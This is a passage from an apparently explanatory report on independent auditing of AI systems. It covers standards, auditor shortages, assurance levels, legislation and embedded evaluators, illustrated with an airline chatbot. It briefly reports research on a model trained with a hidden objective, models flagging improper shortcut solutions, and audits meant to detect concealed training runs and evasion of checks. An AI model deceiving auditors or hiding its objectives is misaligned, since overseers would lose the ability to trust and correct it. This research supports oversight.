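The certificate may still be useful as indirect evidence. A company that has to make someone responsible for its AI and review its own failures is probably more likely to notice an outdated refund policy. But the certificate contains no data on how much more likely, and a passenger can't work out from it how often the chatbot gives wrong answers.

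In 2024, ISO had not yet published AI-specific rules for certifiers, so they worked under a general standard for certifying management systems. ISO (2025) published such rules in July 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006, which accreditation bodies can also use to assess certifiers. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, calls this "a new certification market" and treats compliance with the new standard as necessary for certifiers.

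To prevent conflicts of interest, the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 barred certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits under any name. It also required certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, and a team that understood the kinds of AI in question. An annex set the length of an audit in auditor days, based partly on how many people worked on the client's AI. The published edition keeps sections on conflicts of interest, competence and audit time.

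These rules should make certificates from different certifiers easier to compare. They don't resolve Morini Bianzino's doubt, because they concern certificates for management systems. A company that wants a mark on the AI product itself needs a scheme under other ISO standards. The management certificate can form part of such a scheme, but someone still has to decide what the product must do to pass.

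### Too few auditors, and many skills to find

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI innovation. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) mentions several causes. Anthropic told the agency that talent was concentrated in private AI laboratories. Outside evaluators often lacked suitable test data, and the largest companies and a few elite universities held most of the computing power. Confidentiality agreements could stop red-teamers from sharing what they learned.

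Much of NTIA's evidence came from organisations with an interest in the outcome. Databricks, an AI company, told the agency that the field was not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) described a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts and the supply, and it offers a credential for such experts. NTIA's chapter does not count auditors or vacancies, so the size of the shortage is unclear. But potential auditees and audit providers both said the field needed building up, and they had different reasons for saying so.

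Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) reached the same conclusion in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, also without figures. They added that competition for qualified auditors could make audits slower and more expensive.

Strict independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to commission an annual audit from an organisation with no conflicts of interest, and limits the other services that the auditor may have sold the platform in the previous 12 months. The Mozilla Foundation warned that few organisations were ready for audits of that scope and that many likely candidates had ties to the industry. NTIA recognised that looser requirements would bring in more auditors but might lower the quality of audits.

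One person is unlikely to have all the skills needed to audit the airline's chatbot. Someone has to design the sample of conversations and calculate the margin of error. Recognising a misleading answer takes knowledge of fare rules and consumer law. A security tester needs to try to extract passengers' details, and a software engineer has to trace wrong answers through the logs. The team also needs someone with audit experience to judge whether the evidence supports the report. NTIA would add training in how to gather the views of affected communities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations auditing leading AI developers subcontract or form consortia if they lack some of the necessary expertise.

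Training for this work was new in 2024. The IAPP had launched a certification in AI governance, and the International Algorithmic Auditors Association offered a certificate for auditors of AI and algorithms. ForHumanity had helped develop a narrower certificate programme that trained auditors to look for risks to disabled people. Faveri and colleagues feared that rival programmes would compete by becoming cheaper, faster and less thorough, so they wanted governments to set minimum requirements. NTIA also worried that overly strict credentials could keep capable evaluators out. It suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals might be the most important check on quality. Neither publication offers evidence that auditors with credentials find more faults than those without.

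### Two honest auditors, one chatbot

Auditors' reports are comparable only if the auditors agree on what to check, however many auditors there are. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) surveyed audit systems in other fields, from nursing homes to children's toys, and found that nearly all had specific standards and rules that helped define an audit's scope. AI had no equivalent in 2024, and *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) still found no universally accepted standards a year later.

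Suppose two auditors examine the same version of an airline's chatbot in the same week. The first checks 2,000 conversations about refunds against the fare rules and finds 14 wrong answers. She requires 99.9% of answers to be correct, and the chatbot scores 99.3%, so she reports a failure. The second sends the chatbot 2,000 prompts designed to elicit offensive language and tries 300 times to extract a passenger's details. The chatbot produces no offensive language and reveals no details, so he reports that it met his criteria. Both reports are accurate. If the airline publishes only the second, customers will read that its chatbot passed an independent audit.

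Even if both auditors tested refunds, they could reach different verdicts by using different pass marks. With a pass mark of 99%, the first auditor would have passed the chatbot despite the same 14 errors. Faveri and colleagues ask whether a system should pass "at 50%, 80%, 81%, or some other threshold", and nobody had settled on a threshold for AI audits in general.

Two audits of hiring software differed widely in method. Wilson and Mislove tested pymetrics' code, while ORCAA audited HireVue, another screening company, by assessing documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company. An employer choosing between the two products could not have used the audits to tell which was fairer. HireVue made the comparison harder by requiring a confidentiality agreement to read the full report, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results.

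Costanza-Chock and colleagues also found disagreement about the scope of audits. They asked whether bias audits should focus on unequal outcomes and treat a system's code and methods as unimportant. Among all respondents, 74% disagreed, but only 33% of first-party auditors and 38% of third-party auditors did. These are small groups, but how important an auditor thinks the code is will affect how they plan an audit.

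A direct test of how much audits diverge would have several human auditors examine one company's live system, each using their own criteria. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment that comes fairly close. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The results differed at least partly because the teams had different access.

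The second experiment, in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), used three AI models as auditors. With the same instructions, they each reviewed a sample of 300 solutions to science problems, looking for correct answers reached by an improper shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged about 26% of the solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. All three flagged the same 22%, and the published figures imply that about 47% of the solutions were flagged by at least one model.

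Human auditors might agree more closely than these models, or less. But the experiment shows that when auditors share a criterion, one can still apply it more strictly than another. If the airline hired two auditors, it would need to give them more than a definition of "misleading". They could grade the same hundred conversations separately, discuss every disagreement and write down how to treat similar cases. Their later reports would be easier to compare, and other auditors could use the same examples.

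## The view that AI auditing will mature as financial auditing did

If two auditors disagree about the same chatbot, it may simply be because their profession is young. On this view, AI auditing lacks standards, access to systems, trained people and oversight of the auditors, but it can acquire all four because other industries did. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They don't expect the field to mature by itself, and they call for new institutions, money and research. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or promote auditing, so they know the field firsthand but also stand to gain from its growth.

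### How other industries did it

The United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling new medicines only after a product containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. In aviation, industry leaders had already supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying could not succeed commercially without federal safety rules.

Product testing suggests how AI auditing might find enough qualified people. Independent laboratories now test tens of thousands of types of product, and the safety mark of one, Underwriters Laboratories, appears on 22 billion products a year. Brundage and colleagues infer that qualified testers will eventually appear if enough companies want testing, and that accreditation bodies can check their competence.

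Financial auditing is the closest parallel, because outsiders examine a company's confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors can use. It took its modern form in the 19th century, when large sums were crossing borders to finance American railways. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies that sold securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. A 1934 act created the Securities and Exchange Commission, which required listed companies to have their annual accounts audited too.

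These laws gave auditors clients and access, but the profession still had to decide what an audit should include. In 1938, investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported large stocks of goods that did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork without inspecting the goods, which was normal at the time. The following year, the American accountants' institute told auditors to observe stock counts and to confirm debts directly with the debtors.

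American auditors largely supervised themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets standards for audits of public companies, inspects the firms that conduct them and can punish those that do poor work. By then audits had been compulsory for about 70 years, and scandals had prompted much of the progress toward independent inspection. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to develop much faster and without a catastrophe to force it.

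They also borrow the division of labour in financial auditing, where a company makes statements about itself and an auditor checks them. The "system cards" that AI developers already publish, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results, would take the place of the company's accounts. Auditors would also check whether the developer's safety measures work, much as financial auditors check the internal controls a company uses to prevent errors and fraud.

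### What a mature audit promises

Even now, a financial auditor offers "reasonable assurance", not a guarantee, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. The auditor examines samples, makes judgements about uncertain figures and can miss a skilful forgery. In a review, which is cheaper than an audit, the accountant offers only "limited assurance", reporting in effect that nothing they saw suggested the accounts were wrong.

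Many people believe that an audit rules out fraud, which is more than auditors promise. Accounting researchers have studied this difference since the 1970s and call it the expectation gap. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the gap persists and that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They add that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following procedures so mechanically that they risked missing larger problems.

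Even if AI auditing matured as fully as financial auditing has, the airline's customers could expect at most reasonable assurance about its chatbot, and some would probably still mistake that for a guarantee.

### Eight principles for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues set out what mature auditing would look like for "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the most capable. They propose eight principles:

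1. Auditors should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.
2. They should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Otherwise they might approve its best-known product and overlook a riskier model that only its staff use.
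3. They should state how much assurance the audit gives.
4. They should have deep access to confidential information, with safeguards such as working on the company's premises. If a company withholds something without good reason, they should count that against it.
5. They should keep their findings current. They might review a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release separately, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. A finding should lapse when the conditions it depends on change.
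6. They should be independent experts. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and people should have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.
7. They should follow a standard process but choose their own tests, and keep records that would let another auditor repeat the work. Deciding in advance what counts as a pass would stop them from fitting the criteria to the results.
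8. They should report clearly on scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The company's board would get the full report, and the public a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

The fifth principle differs most from financial auditing, where auditors usually report on a year that has already ended. An AI developer can change its system the day after the audit.

### Four levels of assurance

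The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company. An auditor could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The table summarises the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Level | Scope and access | Taken on trust | What auditors can detect or rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | One system; black-box access to several versions, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements about itself | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards; obvious gaps between policies and documents |
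| AAL-2, moderate: several months or more | One or more systems and wider company practices; grey-box access; incident records; interviews across departments | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high: several years | The whole company; white-box access to all models; training data; any relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large training runs that the company did not disclose |
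| AAL-4, very high: continuous | The whole company, including its hardware; tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards |

Suppose a company announces that it tests every model for hacking ability before release. At AAL-1, auditors would read the testing policy and run their own tests on one model. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests and check its records to see whether managers waited for the results. At AAL-3, they would watch release decisions as they happened and use records of computing power to look for models the company had not mentioned. At AAL-4, they would consider that the company might have falsified those records, and check the hardware itself.

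An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Like "we found no serious fault" in the airline example, this conclusion describes the auditor's search. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated and that the company followed its release procedure.

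Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. In January 2026, when they wrote, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and the rest had little time. They consider a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk to be one of the first audits to reach AAL-1. They add that work at this level would not be thorough enough to count as an audit in some other fields.

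They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 could be achieved by mid-2026 if auditors standardised their methods and found ways to protect companies' secrets. Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

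AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder because auditors would need to know that they had seen everything important. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature with a small change. Proving that nobody has done so is much harder than checking a document. Auditors would need reliable records of how the company had used its computing power, and employees might need to be rewarded for reporting hidden activity. Auditors would also have to monitor the company continuously, because such changes can happen almost instantly.

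Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what a company most needs to protect. Cryptography may help. A developer can use a "zero-knowledge proof" to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but the method still needs too much computation for practical use at scale. Researchers have also tested software that lets an evaluator and a developer keep their information secret from each other, but only on small models not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, which is optimistic because the methods mostly don't yet work at the necessary scale.

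### Training auditors and inspecting their work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that, in January 2026, only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. To increase that number without lowering quality, they propose an accreditation programme with several tiers. Auditors would first show that they understood AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could gain accreditation based on their staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis. Universities could supply many of the recruits.

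A separate body would audit the auditors, as the PCAOB does in finance. It would set minimum standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would be a non-profit outside government, so that it could pay enough to attract experts. Governments would still have final approval of its standards. To keep AI companies and audit firms from controlling it, many of its board members would come from outside both industries.

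One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to publish how often auditors agree when they have the same evidence. Those figures would show whether the profession was maturing. Growth in the number of accredited auditors would not, because auditors with the same qualification could still disagree about the same chatbot.

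### What governments have enacted

Several American states have begun to build parts of this system. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) describes the Illinois law and related laws in California and Virginia. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on these measures, so it is well informed but not neutral.

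The Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to commission an independent third-party audit every year. It sets rules on what auditors can see, how long records must be kept, and what developers must publish. Each developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually, so an auditor can check whether the developer follows it.

California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the law's name for outside auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

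The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of products. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, the provider can do this itself, which makes it a first-party audit. An outside body must do it in some cases, including for many medical devices that already need outside approval. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028.

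The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Signatories agree to independent outside evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that the shortage of evaluators could therefore limit how much outside scrutiny the code produces.

Britain has tried to develop the industry rather than require audits. In a roadmap published in September 2025, the Starmer government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and valued their contribution to the economy at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It projected growth to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap does not oblige any company to commission an audit, and the government that published it left office in 2026.

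### The federal proposals

The proposal closest to the financial model is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), a Republican and a Democrat in the US House of Representatives. It proposed that a federal centre license auditors of the largest frontier developers. A developer would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year if it had annual revenue above $500 million and had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

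Under this June 2026 discussion draft, developers would give auditors access to any unredacted records, systems and staff the auditors reasonably needed, and auditors would report any important limits on their access. A lead auditor would sign each report. If new information showed that an earlier finding no longer held, the auditor would have seven days to tell the government. Developers that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million a day.

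The centre would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified failed to meet the required safety level. Financial auditors can also lose their livelihood over a bad audit. Arthur Andersen, which signed off Enron's accounts, collapsed after the scandal, and the Transparency Coalition cites it as an example of what an audit firm has at stake.

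However, the draft would also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had audited. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues see a case for some protection, because auditors might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They would protect only auditors who followed good practice, and would ensure that either the developer or the auditor remained liable. The draft's protection seems broader, since a careless auditor would usually still be protected.

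The audit rules in the draft would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, explained that it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. It would set national rules for audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). From an accounting perspective, Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson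 Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step but argued that it lacked truly independent verification and a requirement to keep records as events happen. Without such records, an auditor may have to rely on what the company later says it did.

In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described as the company's first support for a federal requirement of this kind. Another member of the House was seeking a committee session that month to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not become law before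 the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Few of these measures would affect the airline. The Illinois law and the federal proposals apply to companies that develop the most capable models. The June draft covers catastrophes, which it defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons and cyberattacks. Wrong refund terms would do far less harm than that. A customer support chatbot would not normally count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act either. California's register might affect the airline indirectly, because the ban as the Transparency Coalition describes it could apply to whoever audits the chatbot, but the airline would still be free not to hire an auditor.

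### Accounts have an agreed measure

The main objection to the comparison with finance is that accountants had something definite to measure. Suppose the airline reports that it paid $40 million in refunds last year. An auditor can add up the payments, compare them with bank statements and contact some of the passengers. Two auditors applying the same accounting rules should reach almost the same total. To measure how often the chatbot misled customers about refunds, they would first have to agree on what counts as misleading, which conversations to sample and who should grade them.

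In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, describes this difficulty for AI in general. It thinks outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and identify risks that companies miss. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts agree little about which risks matter most or how they might arise.

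The June draft shows how hard it is to address this problem in law. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its risks. The definition requires them to consider the probability and size of both but gives no method for estimating them. Each auditor would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence. The government would have to approve these, but two licensed auditors could still measure the same model differently.

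Brundage and colleagues accept that AI has no universally agreed or sufficiently detailed audit criteria, but reply that financial auditors also need professional judgement. An accountant has to estimate, for example, how many of a company's customers will never pay their bills. They also point out that modern food safety rests on more than a century of research, so the lack of good measures today doesn't mean AI will never have them. In the meantime, they would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change as the technology does.

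Their best reply is that auditors can check many important claims without a general measure of AI behaviour. For example, they can establish whether a developer ran the tests it reported and whether its managers followed the release procedure. At the airline, an auditor could establish whether staff removed last year's refund policy on the day the new one took effect. Better access and training would make such findings more dependable.

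Claims about how often a system fails are different because they depend on how many cases were tested. An AAL-4 audit might establish that a developer had reported all its tests honestly, even though the tests were too few to show how often its model made serious mistakes. The airline could solve part of the problem by agreeing with its auditors on an exact definition of a wrong refund answer, so that they could count such answers. They would still need to check enough conversations to support a claim about the failure rate, and that number depends on statistics, however mature the profession becomes.

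## The view that audits paid for by the audited company create false confidence

Companies pay the financial auditors who check their accounts, and AI companies hire outside assessors on much the same terms. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they have selected. That leaves out audits that journalists and academics conduct uninvited, but it fairly describes the assessments that companies like to cite.

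Critics doubt that better standards and training will achieve much while companies pay for their own audits. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, and the critics argue that a lenient audit can leave the public worse off than no audit.

### How a weak audit can be worse than none

Suppose the airline wants to reassure people about its chatbot. It can get a favourable report without anyone telling a lie:

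1. It picks and pays the auditor. It invites three firms to bid and chooses one known for being easy to work with, which hopes to win next year's contract too.
2. It narrows the scope. The contract covers offensive language and data leaks but leaves out refunds, where the chatbot makes most of its serious mistakes.
3. It controls access. The auditor gets a test copy of the chatbot and a folder of policies, but no customer complaints.
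4. It controls publication. A confidentiality agreement covers the full report, and the airline writes the public summary.
5. It cites the result. Its website says that an independent auditor has examined the chatbot.
6. Other people relax. A travel agency that had planned to test the chatbot before recommending it decides not to bother, and a regulator with few staff investigates another airline.

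There are real examples of most of these steps. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. *Outsider Oversight* gives the HireVue audit as an example of a company coming between a hired auditor and the public. It also reports that the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if the figure was right, it covered only accuracy, which suited the company, while much of the legal action against Clearview concerned how it had obtained images of people's faces.

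Whether the airline's audit does more harm than good depends on the sixth step. A weak audit does harm when it replaces more checking than it adds. In an invented example, a hundred companies are each about to buy a chatbot, and 50 of the chatbots have a serious fault. If the buyers run their own tests and catch half of the faulty ones, 25 faulty chatbots go into service. If the buyers instead trust a weak audit that catches only 5 of the 50, and skip their own tests, 45 go into service. If they have the audit and keep testing, they catch about half of those 45, and about 23 go into service, slightly fewer than without the audit.

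Buyers could protect themselves by giving weak audits little weight, but only if they can recognise them. Suppose 50 of 100 chatbots are faulty and all the sound ones pass. If a weak audit catches 5 of the faulty ones, 45 of the 95 that pass are faulty, or 47%. If a better audit catches 40, only 10 of the 60 that pass are faulty, or 17%. A buyer who reads "passed an independent audit" on a website can't tell which figure applies.

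There is less evidence for the sixth step than for the others. *Outsider Oversight* relies partly on a comparison with audits of companies' environmental and social records, where vague criteria can turn certificates into "cheap talk". If buyers already regard AI audits as cheap talk, a weak audit wastes money but misleads few people. Still, even the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which sees real benefits in outside assessment, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

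### Standards that go out of date

A company can arrange a narrow audit more easily when it has many standards to choose from. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) calls the current effort to write AI audit standards "actively harmful". It argues that the effort produces inconsistent standards that companies often ignore, and that so many competing projects make it harder for any one method to become the norm.

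They also think any fixed standard for AI will soon be obsolete because products change quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, then the ability to interpret images, then the ability to create them. Larger models can also develop abilities that nobody predicted. For example, when image generators began to produce readable text inside pictures, tests for biased language became relevant to them as well as to chatbots.

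People find new uses for existing models, too. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, an ability that earlier evaluations of the model had not tested. Finally, the surrounding technology changes. A model that is no help to a bioterrorist today might become dangerous once better biological design software is available.

The same could happen to the airline. A checklist written for chatbots that only answer questions would not cover refund payments. If the airline added its refund tool later, an auditor could complete the checklist without testing the part of the system that pays out money.

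Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent audit standards board that would keep revising audit methods, citing similar bodies for nuclear energy, medicines and accounting. The board would have auditors examine how a company develops and monitors its systems as well as the finished product, since inspectors of medicines and nuclear plants can't establish safety from the end result alone. Auditors would also look at safety culture. In aviation, assessors ask employees how important safety is in their work, and an AI auditor could ask whether junior staff feel able to delay a launch. People harmed by AI systems would help decide what audits should cover.

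These examples are good evidence that detailed standards become outdated. They are weaker evidence that writing standards does harm, because Manheim and colleagues argue mainly from comparisons with other industries and don't measure any harm from the competing standards. Some standards also go out of date slowly. ISO/IEC 42001 has no list of tests that could become obsolete, but for the same reason its certificate is little evidence of how a chatbot behaves. A standards board would have to keep deciding how specific to make its criteria, given that more specific ones don't last as long.

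A board could also come under the influence of the companies it is supposed to restrain, which Manheim and colleagues acknowledge has happened in the regulation of medicines. Even with up-to-date standards, the airline would still be paying for its own audit and could look for the auditor who applied them most leniently.

### Auditors whom the company did not choose

Inioluwa Deborah Raji led the work on the 2020 procedure for auditing AI from inside a company. In 2022, she and three colleagues argued in *Outsider Oversight* that American policy had come to rely too heavily on audits that companies commission, pay for and control.

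One reason for this view is that auditors can come under pressure. Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. Another reason is that internal auditors tend to look for problems that worry the company's customers or regulators. The maker of a predictive policing tool will naturally think first about the police officers who use it, though the people living in the neighbourhoods they patrol may have more to lose.

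Outsiders have also corrected official testers. NIST regularly tested facial recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until after the Algorithmic Justice League's *Gender Shades* audit drew attention to them. It then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST is a government agency, so the wish to keep a client can't explain the omission. Payment by the audited company is therefore only one cause of narrow audits, which is an argument for having several kinds of auditor who ask different questions.

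*Outsider Oversight* compares audit systems by five features of their design. Applied to the airline, they would raise these questions:

- **Target and scope.** Who decides that the chatbot needs an audit, and what the audit covers? Public inspectors in other fields often start from a complaint or an estimate of risk, because they can't inspect everyone.
- **Independence.** Who selects and pays the auditor, and how often must the airline change auditors?
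- **Privileges.** Can the auditor demand the logs, and does the law protect them if the airline sues?
- **Professional standards.** What qualifications does the auditor need, and which rules of conduct apply?
- **Action afterwards.** Who has to publish the findings, and who has to act on them?

Legal protection matters most to uninvited auditors, because a researcher who poses as hundreds of customers to test the chatbot may be breaking the airline's terms of use. The last feature matters to every auditor. Without it, a company can read a critical report and do nothing, which had happened to most auditors in the 2022 survey.

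The main difficulty is finding enough outside auditors. Some proposals would give the job to government agencies, but they have few people to do it. A 2022 American bill would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts for work that could have covered hiring software, credit scoring and much else. Laws that open companies' systems to outsiders can also restrict who qualifies. *Outsider Oversight* criticises the EU's Digital Services Act for giving this access only to academic researchers, which excludes journalists and campaign groups.

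### Evaluators with a desk at the company

These arguments became more pressing in September 2026, when the companies themselves began asking for outside scrutiny. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. To let others verify the slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading company embed a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, with ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement whether or not other companies followed.

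Amodei concedes part of the critics' case in his essay. As Ball (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei writes of Anthropic's long public reports on its models that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Two critics of a plan to seat evaluators beside a company's staff told *Scientific American* that the evaluators would soon lose their detachment (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to go for Friday drinks with the staff, make friends and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that overseers come to share the outlook of the people they oversee.

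Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. It is hard to talk candidly with a company's engineers every week without getting to know them. So deciding how closely auditors should work with a company partly means weighing the risk that they miss problems against the risk that they excuse them.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The record there gives the critics some support. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors were often too deferential to the banks. Unlike METR, these supervisors worked for a public institution with legal powers over the banks, and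 the banks couldn't decide to stop hosting them.

The other dispute is about publication. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since a report that explained exactly how to defeat a model's safeguards could do harm. Edwards objects, more practically, that commercial and political interests will influence what the company removes. A company could call almost any detail of how it trains a model "proprietary".

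AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to answer such objections without giving up the idea. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and also Miles Brundage, whose proposals for mature auditing rely heavily on deep access. They ask that:

- no AI company own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings;
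- companies embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree;
- evaluators have full editorial control and direct contact with the board, with redactions that expire and protect only listed interests such as privacy and security;
- evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

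Many signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they would benefit if companies accepted the proposal. But the conditions restrict the evaluators too. The biggest remaining gap is that the letter rules out payment that depends on the findings but not a flat fee from the company. An evaluator on a flat fee could still worry about losing the next contract after a harsh report. The letter calls for secure funding but doesn't name anyone to provide it.

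By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation on advanced AI cover both embedded evaluators and auditing. Such legislation could make it harder for a company to dismiss evaluators who displeased it.

### The White House accord

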